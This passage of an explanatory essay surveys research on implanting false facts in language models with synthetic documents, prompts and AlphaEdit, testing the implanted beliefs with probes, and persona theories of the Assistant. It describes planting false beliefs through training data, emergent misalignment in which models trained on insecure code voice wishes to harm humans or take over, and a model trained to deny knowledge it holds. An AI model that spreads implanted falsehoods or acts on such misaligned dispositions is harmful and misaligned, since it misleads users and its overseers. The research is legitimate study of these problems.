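L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum covers the document's tokens but not the marker, so the model learns to write such text after the marker without learning to produce the marker. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which post-training had already turned into an assistant, and tested it in ordinary chats without the marker.

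They also kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, a technique called LoRA. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank, in this case 64. When they used a rank of one, as ROME does, one pass through the documents worked much less well than the usual method, but ten passes worked about as well. The rank-one form of ROME's update is therefore probably not the main reason its edits fail to spread.

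The variety of the documents matters more. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the models answered direct questions about the fact just as well but used it much less in indirectly related tasks. The usual test of an edit, asking the model to repeat the new fact, would not have detected this difference.

### Twenty-four false facts

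The researchers chose 24 false facts in four classes, which differ in how much a model has to unlearn.

| Class | Example | What the model already has |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the end of its training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No text that contradicts the claim |
| Events before the end of its training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some text that contradicts it |
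| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history that rules it out |

The researchers compared synthetic documents with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, Junfeng Fang and colleagues' successor to ROME and MEMIT.

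AlphaEdit tries to prevent side effects on facts that should stay the same. Suppose the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys of those facts, and Δ is the change that would insert the new one. AlphaEdit multiplies Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ is zero or very close to it. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

and the preserved keys return the same values as before. This protects unrelated facts, but it does nothing to update the facts that ought to change with the edit.

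AlphaEdit needs short statements, so Claude 4 Sonnet split each description into single claims and rewrote them as replacements, such as replacing 350°F with 450°F after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is". This was difficult for complicated facts. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but using a phrase long enough to identify it makes the activations that AlphaEdit uses less precise. Writing many more replacements for each claim didn't consistently improve the results. The results are therefore good evidence of how well AlphaEdit implants a whole story, but weaker evidence of how well it makes the simple replacements it was designed for, such as Seattle to London.

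### Baking cakes at 450°F

Cakes typically bake at about 350°F (177°C). To test whether a model had absorbed the false figure of 450°F (232°C), Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks where the temperature matters but is not the subject. These included writing code for a smart oven, building a web page with a sample recipe, and answering a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries. In another test, the model had to make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions, of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The baking temperature affects how long an oven lasts, so it should affect the estimate.

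Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better. The researchers discarded ambiguous responses, so their rates cover only answers that clearly favoured one version. Models trained on synthetic documents usually used the false facts, as did prompted models, although both did so less in practical tasks when the facts were egregiously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models use the false facts. The synthetic documents were all in English, but the models trained on them gave equivalent answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

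The Fermi estimates are harder to interpret than the results of the other tasks. Another false fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios. Three models estimated the yearly income of university courses that combine psychology with finance. The document-trained model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not cite it. A model can therefore mention an implanted fact in its reasoning without the fact affecting its conclusion much.

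Prompted models did much worse when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the instructions warned the model that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models then often returned to the truth, while models trained on documents changed their answers only slightly. Both kinds of model also debated Claude 4 Sonnet, which spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact would cause. The models trained on documents usually held their position on all but the most implausible facts, and often tried to persuade their opponent.

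One published debate was about a proposed amendment to remove abortion protections from the Kansas constitution. Voters rejected the amendment in August 2022, with 59% against. The model trained on documents maintained throughout that it had passed by 52% to 48%, and explained the result by high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model admitted at the end that its account was full of contradictions. However, the opponent mostly argued that the story was implausible, which is a weaker challenge than citing the official result.

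Longer reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. In one example, it considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still chose 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Models switched positions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the beliefs are deep, but the researchers also suggest that models simply haven't been trained to question what they believe.

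### A law of gravity that the model both uses and rejects

The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false. Other egregiously false facts were similarly fragile. When a model had to compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds, neither prompting nor synthetic documents could reliably make it choose the false one.

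By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, this is a poor candidate for a belief about gravity. But people can be similarly inconsistent. A student may use the wrong formula in every exercise and still spot the same error in someone else's work. We would probably say that she knows the right formula but has a bad habit, or that she has two conflicting beliefs and the question determines which one she uses.

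The wording of the task may also explain part of the result. The researchers told the model that a different language model with some false beliefs had written the text. In some cases, this exposed more falsehoods than telling the model that it was the writer. Anyone told that a physics text contains an error will look first at its strangest claim. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same instruction with a text that states the correct inverse-square law. If the model fully believed the false law, it should object to the correct one. If it objected to whichever law the text stated, the instruction would be responsible.

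### What a probe can still tell apart

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They trained truth probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classed the implanted version as true and the original version as false. Facts implanted with synthetic documents usually passed, except the most egregious ones.

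Facts supplied in a prompt usually passed the probe test too, although the models often abandoned them when challenged. So the probe may respond to whatever the model currently treats as true, including an assumption adopted for one conversation. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

The researchers therefore designed a stricter test, called adversarial probing, which searches for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and known truths. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and collected questions about 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed just by recognising anything the model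 had learned from synthetic documents.

The probe detected all the subtle and egregious falsehoods. It missed all the false events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it. A linear probe could not distinguish the model's representations of those missed events from its representations of real knowledge. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe also detected some of the earlier events it had missed, so the training had left a trace in how the model represented them, though not necessarily one related to truth.

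Slocum and colleagues treat a high error rate from these probes as a sign of genuine belief, but they don't treat a probe's success at detecting implanted facts as proof that the model disbelieves them. This is because the documents about implanted facts differ from ordinary text, and a probe can rely on that difference. To find out what their probe had learned, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the matching features responded to false statements, as expected. Others responded to words that describe something as normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do. Similarly, a person may remember that she got some of her beliefs from a particular magazine and still hold them as firmly as the rest.

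Another group of features cast more doubt on the claim that the model believes the facts. These features responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as imaginary worlds that defy physics, and they counted against truth in the probe. The model may therefore represent some implanted facts partly as suppositions.

The facts that escaped detection were also the easiest to implant. Before any training, the model already leaned towards many of the false claims about recent events. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claims denied that they had happened. Accepting such a claim doesn't require the model to give up an earlier belief. The false claims about the three earlier events are better evidence that a belief can be replaced, because the original training data contradicted those claims.

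### Agreement without learning

Other researchers have criticised the tests on which mechanistic editing methods succeed. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that many methods score almost perfectly on conventional measures even though the edited models are still prone to producing the original fact. They call this superficial editing, and trace part of it to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, describe a related problem they call surface compliance, in which an edited model may give the answer the editor wants without having learned the new fact.

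In the Kansas example, the researchers warned the AlphaEdit model that it had just learned something false, then asked about the vote. It replied that voters had defeated the amendment, so the true answer was still available to it. But one such reply doesn't show that the edit had ever worked on the direct question. A thorough diagnosis has to test the same model with and without the warning.

Implanting a fact by training on documents can also change unrelated beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether related beliefs changed as they should. For example, a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 should become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. A model with 3 billion weights updated such beliefs in the right direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion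 weights mostly left the controls alone, but did not always update the related beliefs strongly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar limit in models trained on conversations with liberal or conservative opinions, whose other answers changed less as the questions moved further from the original topics.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied the tests of belief depth to Qwen3-8B, training 25 separate models on one false fact each. They also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a middle-layer activation is pushing the model towards, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The original model produced a strong signal of falsity for false facts. A model trained on documents about a false fact produced little such signal for that fact, but still produced it for false facts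 it had not been trained on. This is useful support for Slocum and colleagues, because the lens does not depend on a probe trained with labelled truths and falsehoods. However, a weak signal of falsity can also occur without belief, for instance if a model accepts a premise for the sake of a story.

The training did make these models less able to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various names were real or fictional and calculated

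separation = average p(real) for 24 real names − average p(real) for 24 fictional names

A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell them apart scores 0. The models trained on a single false fact lost much of the original model's ability to do this, and they lost more than models trained with the alternative method that the two researchers were developing. A model might therefore accept an implanted fact partly because it has become more credulous. But the models still registered other false facts as false, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the loss was not general.

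The alternative method trains one model on documents about thousands of false facts. A marked field in the prompt states the relevant fact before each document, so the model learns to write as if whatever appears in the field were true. Sutradhar and Roger then put new facts in the field. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the field or the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

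For some types of question, the model used a fact from its prompt nearly as often as a model whose weights had been trained on that fact. But it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged, even though the Jacobian lens showed no sign that it represented the fact as false. Additional training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the success rate further. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the higher rate is harder to trust because they had trained the model directly on what they were measuring.

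### Documents that announce their own falsehood

Unlike the Space Needle edit, synthetic documents supply sources and apparent evidence for a claim. A rational reader would care whether those sources were reliable. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models do by revising the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made little difference, and the most important factors were whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

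In another experiment, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the document's untrue statements. When they asked the model about such documents, it easily recognised them as false. Training on them still implanted the facts about as well as before, except for the egregious ones.

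This is hard to describe as a rational revision of belief. In Bayesian reasoning, many documents can together overcome a low starting credence. If 2,000 independent documents were each 1% more likely to exist if the claim were true than if it were false, together they would multiply its odds by 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. But these documents all came from one source and carried notices that the source was lying, so someone who understood this should hardly have changed her mind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did learn which tag to trust, but it had first seen many examples. Slocum's models could read the warnings, yet the training did not use that ability.

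Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a false description as true while talking to the user. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

The models were more responsive to what they read in a conversation. In one test, the model appeared to search the web and find a full description of the true facts, and its use of the implanted fact then fell substantially. This looks like the ability to revise that Helton requires of a believer. But when the search returned the false description, the original model shifted about as far toward the false claim, although it had good reason to reject it. The model seems to accept the claims on an authoritative page whether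 they are right or wrong, which is a form of responsiveness to evidence but not a very discriminating one.

### How the three views explain the results

On the agent view, the documents gave the Assistant a new belief, which it uses when it writes code and defends when someone argues with it. The best evidence for this is a comparison with pretence. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often dropped the falsehood. For subtle falsehoods and events within the period of its training data, a model trained on documents was much more likely to keep it, as a believer would. The agent theorist can explain the gravity result as a conflict between fragmented beliefs, but must also accept that the Assistant acquired these beliefs irrationally.

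A simulator theorist can point out that the documents came from many imagined authors who all agreed. A model that learns to predict them will attribute the same opinion to most of the speakers it imitates, including the Assistant. When the researchers ask the model to critique someone else's physics, it may imitate a critic who knows the standard law. The simulator view also explains why training a model to pretend had no effect on its ordinary answers, since the false claim belonged to a role set up by the instruction. The view has more difficulty with the documents that carried notices that they were false. A model that represents authors should distinguish an honest author from one whose text is labeled a lie, and should not give the Assistant the liar's opinion.

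The database view can easily explain why the notices failed. A database stores entries without evaluating them, and thousands of documents change thousands of entries, including many that a mechanistic edit would miss. On this view, the two questions in the gravity result retrieved different entries. But the documents did not contain a maintenance budget for every bakery or the code for a smart oven, so the database theorist has to add a system that selects the right entries, combines them and applies the result to new tasks. The more this system does, the less it matters that the information began as stored text.

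### Whether resembling ordinary knowledge is enough

Belief depth compares an implanted fact with what the model learned in pretraining. If the model believes what it learned there, we have good reason to count an implanted fact that passes every comparison as a belief too. But Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, because pretraining aims at prediction, not truth. If they are right, an implanted fact might match pretrained knowledge perfectly and still not be a belief. Synthetic document finetuning can't add the aim of truth, because it also trains the model for prediction.

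However, the models in these experiments had already been through post-training, and the tests compared the implanted facts with the models' knowledge after that stage. If post-training gave a model's states the function of supporting true answers, a fact implanted later might take on that function by doing the same job. Similarly, a false entry that a forger adds to a ship's log is still subject to the log's standard of accuracy, even though the forger did not care about the truth. Someone who thinks a state's function depends on its own history can reply that post-training never selected the implanted state. On that view, two facts could affect everything the model says and does in the same way, yet only the older one would be a belief. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would reject this result.

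The comparison can also count against the agent view. Suppose some implanted facts are like the model's ordinary knowledge. The model learned those facts even when every document about them carried a notice that it was false, so it may have learned its ordinary knowledge with equally little regard for the sources. A model might then answer that the Space Needle is in Seattle because many consistent documents gave that location, and it might have learned "London" just as readily if they had given that instead. People also pick up many beliefs by repetition, and some still believe a story after learning that its author made it up, but they can usually discount a source they know to be lying. To test whether training can give a model this ability, a researcher could first teach it that documents labeled false are unreliable, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tags, and then try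 to implant the cake temperature again.

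## 2026: whether a character's beliefs are the model's beliefs

Slocum and colleagues' models recommended baking cakes at 450°F in ordinary chats, where the speaker is the Assistant. The false documents may have changed the Assistant's opinion about cakes, the information that every character the model can play relies on, or which character was answering. A theory from February 2026 helps distinguish these possibilities.

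In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apply the simulator view to post-trained models. In their theory, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with this persona. Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others, and aim to state it clearly and collect the evidence for it.

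Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the language model but think it makes sense to attribute them to characters in the text it writes. In one passage that a Claude model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. We can say that Linda expects David to help her without saying that the model expects it. Marks and colleagues speak of the Assistant's beliefs in the same way. Unlike Linda's beliefs, however, the Assistant's can affect people outside the text. For example, a traveller may fly to the wrong city because the Assistant has a false belief about where the Space Needle is.

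### What training reveals about the Assistant

The persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If developers train a model to answer a message x with a reply y, the theory asks what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predicts that the Assistant will become more like that character. In Bayesian terms,

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) · p(y | x, c)

where c is a character that the Assistant might be and ∝ means "is proportional to".

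This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models' output then included wishes to harm humans or take over the world. The code contained nothing about harming humans, but a programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely than most to be malicious.

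Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% credence that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write insecure code unasked with probability 0.6, and an honest one would do so by mistake with probability 0.02. One example of unrequested insecure code raises the credence to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would leave the credence at 1%. Researchers find that adding such a request to the training examples, which they call inoculation prompting, prevents the broader misalignment.

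Similar training can change what a model says about ordinary facts. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it said the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues think the training made the model more confident that the Assistant lives in the 19th century. A researcher who checked only the number of states might think someone had edited that fact.

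Statements about an assistant can also change how it behaves. In another 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin speaking. The model had learned a fact about a character the way it learns other facts, and used it when playing that character.

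Evidence from models' internal activations also supports the theory. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in these activations that tracks how much the speaker resembles an AI assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Another group found a feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active when the model becomes emergently misaligned. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it increases the misalignment, and weakening it has the opposite effect. In these cases, training seems to have drawn on characters that the model already represented.

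### Mistakes that do not suit the character

Some of what chatbots write does not resemble any human character. Models that are good at mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said the equation was true.

Marks and colleagues explain such cases by comparing the model to an author. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The number might also have nothing to do with the character, for instance if the author is hiding a code in the digits. Only this last possibility would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues think chatbots' strange mistakes usually come from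 the model's limited abilities as an author. In the arithmetic case, they guess that the model was trying to combine two pictures of the Assistant, one who says no to trick questions and one who knows arithmetic.

This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any mistake fits if humanlike mistakes are due to the character and strange ones are due to the author. To test the explanation, a researcher would need independent evidence of what the model has stored, such as probe results or the model's answers when it plays other characters.

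Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant's beliefs and goals explain everything a chatbot does. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", named after an alien creature from horror fiction. It has goals of its own and can pursue them through the Assistant, its mask, much as an actor playing Hamlet could make the prince argue for higher pay for actors. On an intermediate view, training may create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks.

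One of their examples shows how a router could make a model's statements misleading even though no character lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be sincere even though the model had stored the results.

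The evidence on these views is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A model that has only been pretrained behaves the same way, and this behavior shows no sign of an agent with goals outside the chat. But in another test, they wrote a user's message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be asked to solve a probability problem if a coin landed heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The version that had only been pretrained typically split close to evenly between the two.

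The words in that test were the user's, yet they reflected the Assistant's preferences. On the shoggoth view, this can mean that the model itself has acquired those preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle which view is right. The leakage would also complicate editing only the Assistant's beliefs, since the edited beliefs might spread to other speakers in the same way.

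### Three targets for an edit

The comparison with an author suggests three ways to make a chatbot say that the Space Needle is in London. A researcher could make the author misinformed, give a mistaken opinion to the Assistant alone, or have a different character answer. An extension of the earlier formula for models with many authors separates these:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c, K)

Here K is the model's stored information about the world, which all its characters can draw on. An edit can change K, change how the Assistant answers (the term for c = Assistant) without changing K, or change p(c | x), the probability that each character is speaking. The table shows what a clean edit of each kind should do.

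| Test after the edit | Stored information changed | Only the Assistant's opinion changed | A different character answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in an ordinary chat where the tower is | London | London | London |
| Have the model play a present-day travel agent and ask again | London | Seattle | Seattle |
| Ask in an ordinary chat about something unrelated | Same answer as before | Same answer as before | Often a different answer |

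The usual test of an edit covers only the top row, where all three give the same result. ROME probably comes closest to changing the stored information, because the tower's name triggers the change whoever is speaking. Synthetic documents that say the tower is in London should also change K. A researcher could change only the Assistant's opinion by following the Pangolin experiment and training the model on statements that the Assistant thinks the tower is in London. Training on archaic bird names changed the character more broadly, and the answer of 38 states was part of that change.

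In practice, these edits can overlap. If training changes enough of the Assistant's opinions, we may not be able to say whether it is the same character. Changing K also doesn't have to affect every character, because a character can lack information that the model has, as Linda does. For example, a travel agent in a story set in 1970 might still send visitors to Seattle after K changes.

### What a model represents while it plays Darwin

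A chatbot that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing such a role changes what the model represents as true. The study used Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people and five typical figures of a period.

For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous ether transmits light waves. All these statements are false today, so a difference between the two sets can't be due to whether they are true. The researchers also wrote true statements that the person would have accepted or rejected.

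The researchers produced the personas in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge. Another was a prompt containing up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life. For persona finetuning, they trained the model on 300 questions with answers that a Claude model had written in character. For character training, they wrote a short constitution for each character's voice and outlook, and another model wrote answers that followed it. They trained the model to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself in the character's voice. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, without any historical character.

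With only a prompt, Llama answered in character every time it was asked about personal details such as its name and birthplace. With persona finetuning, it did so 98.4% of the time.

Truth probes then measured what had changed inside the models. To compare different models, the researchers rescaled each probe's score s so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

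The lift is the calibrated score after training minus the score before. A lift of 1 would raise a typical falsehood's score to that of a typical truth. The researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model, because training can change the direction in which a model represents truth.

They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests. In one, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

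| Method | Probe lift | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts are measured slightly differently. The figure for character training comes from layer 30 and is the lift for claims the person believed minus the lift for claims the person would have rejected. At layer 56, which the researchers used for emergent misalignment, that difference is 0.201. The figure of 0.28 covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the two percentages beside it cover 13 categories of false statement. The table therefore shows clearly that persona finetuning had the weakest effect, but it is poor evidence of how much larger the effect of emergent misalignment is than that of character training.

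After persona finetuning, the false claims that the historical figures believed had an average probe score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths they accepted. Finetuning raised the false claims' average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand. That was already well above the score of typical falsehoods, perhaps because these claims are plausible or common in old books.

The finetuned models stood by their characters' true beliefs 64.9% of the time, so they were not simply playing people who give way. Darwin was a careful scientist and might have reconsidered on hearing that many experts disagreed, but this doesn't fully explain why the models so rarely stood by false claims. They often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, which suggests that they were using modern knowledge to decide which of the character's opinions to defend.

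However, when the historical person would have rejected a false claim, the model defended it only 0.5% of the time. The statements' probe scores also helped predict which ones the model would defend. The rate at which it defended them rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above. This correlation was weak, but it appeared for 14 of the 15 personas.

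Character training had a deeper effect on Llama, which became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths. The new probes also gave lower truth ratings than before to truths that the character's contemporaries had rejected. The original probe did not confirm this drop, perhaps because the training had moved the truth direction a long way, but it did confirm that falsehoods the character believed had become more truthlike.

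Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play selects a persona the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. They confirmed that emergent misalignment still had the larger effect when character models received the same amount of training by a similar recipe. The persona selection model can explain this: a model told to be Darwin may still have the Assistant in the background, playing Darwin, while training on bad medical advice changes the Assistant itself. However, some claims in the category with the largest lift endorse people who committed atrocities, so a higher score there may reflect a change in what the model approves of more than in what it believes is true.

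### Why persuasive prompts affected probes more

Slocum and colleagues found that false facts supplied in a prompt usually passed a standard truth probe, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that persona prompts barely changed how Llama represented truth. Both groups used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model does not explain the difference.

The persuasive prompts of Slocum's group gave the model reasons to treat one particular claim as true. A prompt to be Darwin specifies who is speaking and when he lived, but it gives no argument for the ether and need not mention it. A good historical novelist can write Darwin's letters without coming to doubt modern physics, but she might change her mind after reading a persuasive article. In terms of the three targets, the persona prompt mainly changes who speaks, while the persuasive prompt changes what counts as a fact about the world in the conversation.

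Slocum's group also put each test statement in the Assistant's turn, while Sturgeon's group put it in the user's turn. A model could represent a statement in the user's turn as someone else's claim, whether or not Darwin would believe it. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the Assistant's turn, so placement is unlikely to be the main reason the two groups' results differ.

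Differences in scoring may matter more. Slocum's group scored each fact pass or fail, whereas Sturgeon's group measured the average change across 120 statements, most of which a persona prompt would not have mentioned. A strong effect on a few topics might barely change that average.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same persuasive article about the ether to a model playing Darwin and to the ordinary Assistant. If the probe's score rose equally in both cases, the argument would be responsible and the role would matter little. If it rose only for Darwin, the role would be making the model more likely to represent the claim as true. Until someone runs this test, the two studies are best read as evidence about different kinds of prompt.

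### Whether Qwen3 predicts itself

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests what a model does with documents about its own mistakes, a question raised by the Pangolin result. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents that said Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood and also gave the correct fact. In one case, the documents said that Qwen3 wrongly thinks the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it actually uses zinc.

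The researchers compared two hypotheses. If the model predicts what the Qwen3 persona would say, it should answer "magnesium" when speaking as Qwen3 and "zinc" when speaking as someone else. If the model is the persona, Qwen3 has access to everything the model has learned and, because it is supposed to be honest, should answer "zinc" under every name. To vary the name, the researchers used instructions before the conversation to tell the model it was Qwen3 or Claude, ask it to role-play Qwen3, or give it no identity.

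After training, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen3 under every identity. It tended to state the falsehood as its own opinion more often as Qwen3 than as Claude or with no identity, and did so most often when asked to role-play Qwen3. For example, when asked whether the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase can work without lipoic acid, the model answered "True" in one conversation as Qwen3 and, correctly, "False" in another as Claude.

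This comes close to a clean edit of the Assistant's opinion. If the documents had worked only by repeating the falsehood, the model should have been just as wrong when it spoke as Claude. That happened with the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which is already common in ordinary text. The model rarely adopted another harmless falsehood, about haemoglobin.

The effect was also limited. The model was much less likely to adopt falsehoods that could harm the user, such as the claim that the poisonous gas nickel carbonyl forms only under industrial conditions. False answers appeared within 500 training steps when the model answered directly, but took more than 3,000 to reach the same level when it reasoned first. When the researchers put documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model said that Qwen3 was mistaken but did not make the mistake itself.

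In a related test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. A model that faithfully predicted Qwen3 should have refused to answer questions about 2025. It refused 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3. Before it learned the facts, it refused at least 36% of the time. So the Qwen3 character mostly used whatever the model had learned, including facts that Qwen3 was not supposed to have.

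The researchers concluded that the model behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. They think it very plausible that even the small effect came from following instructions, because telling a model that it is Qwen3 may work as an instruction to act as Qwen3 reportedly does. They propose training the model to identify as a given persona and then removing the instruction, so that the prompt could not be the cause of any false answers that remained.

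The result suggests that it is possible, but hard, to edit the Assistant's opinions without changing the model's stored information. A researcher who wanted only the Assistant to get the Space Needle's location wrong would have to overcome the model's tendency to use everything it has stored when it answers as the Assistant.

### What could hold the belief

These experiments compare a character with a model, but other things might hold beliefs too. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He first sets aside whether language models have real beliefs by introducing quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing it. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses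 this definition only for his new term, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still use the term.

We can say that an edit changed a quasi-belief about the Space Needle without first deciding what a belief is. But this leaves open whether the quasi-belief is subject to a standard of truth, as Hofweber and colleagues require of a belief.

Something must still have the quasi-belief. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, summarise four candidates that Chalmers considers:

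- The model, which takes part in a vast number of conversations at once.
- A hardware instance, meaning one copy of the model running on particular machines.
- A thread, which is tied to the memory and context of a single conversation.
- A virtual instance, which can continue from one conversation to another.

Chalmers prefers virtual instances when a single model produces all the replies, and threads when several models contribute to what seems to the user like one conversation partner. In the abstract of his Selfridge Lecture at Lehigh University, he compares the situation with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have separate memories at work and at home.

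An online shopping cart illustrates how such a thing could be real. Several computers around the world may store and display the same cart, but *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that the customer still has one cart, which keeps its contents and responds reliably. The comparison shows that something can persist without being tied to one piece of hardware, but not that it has beliefs, since a shopping cart has none.

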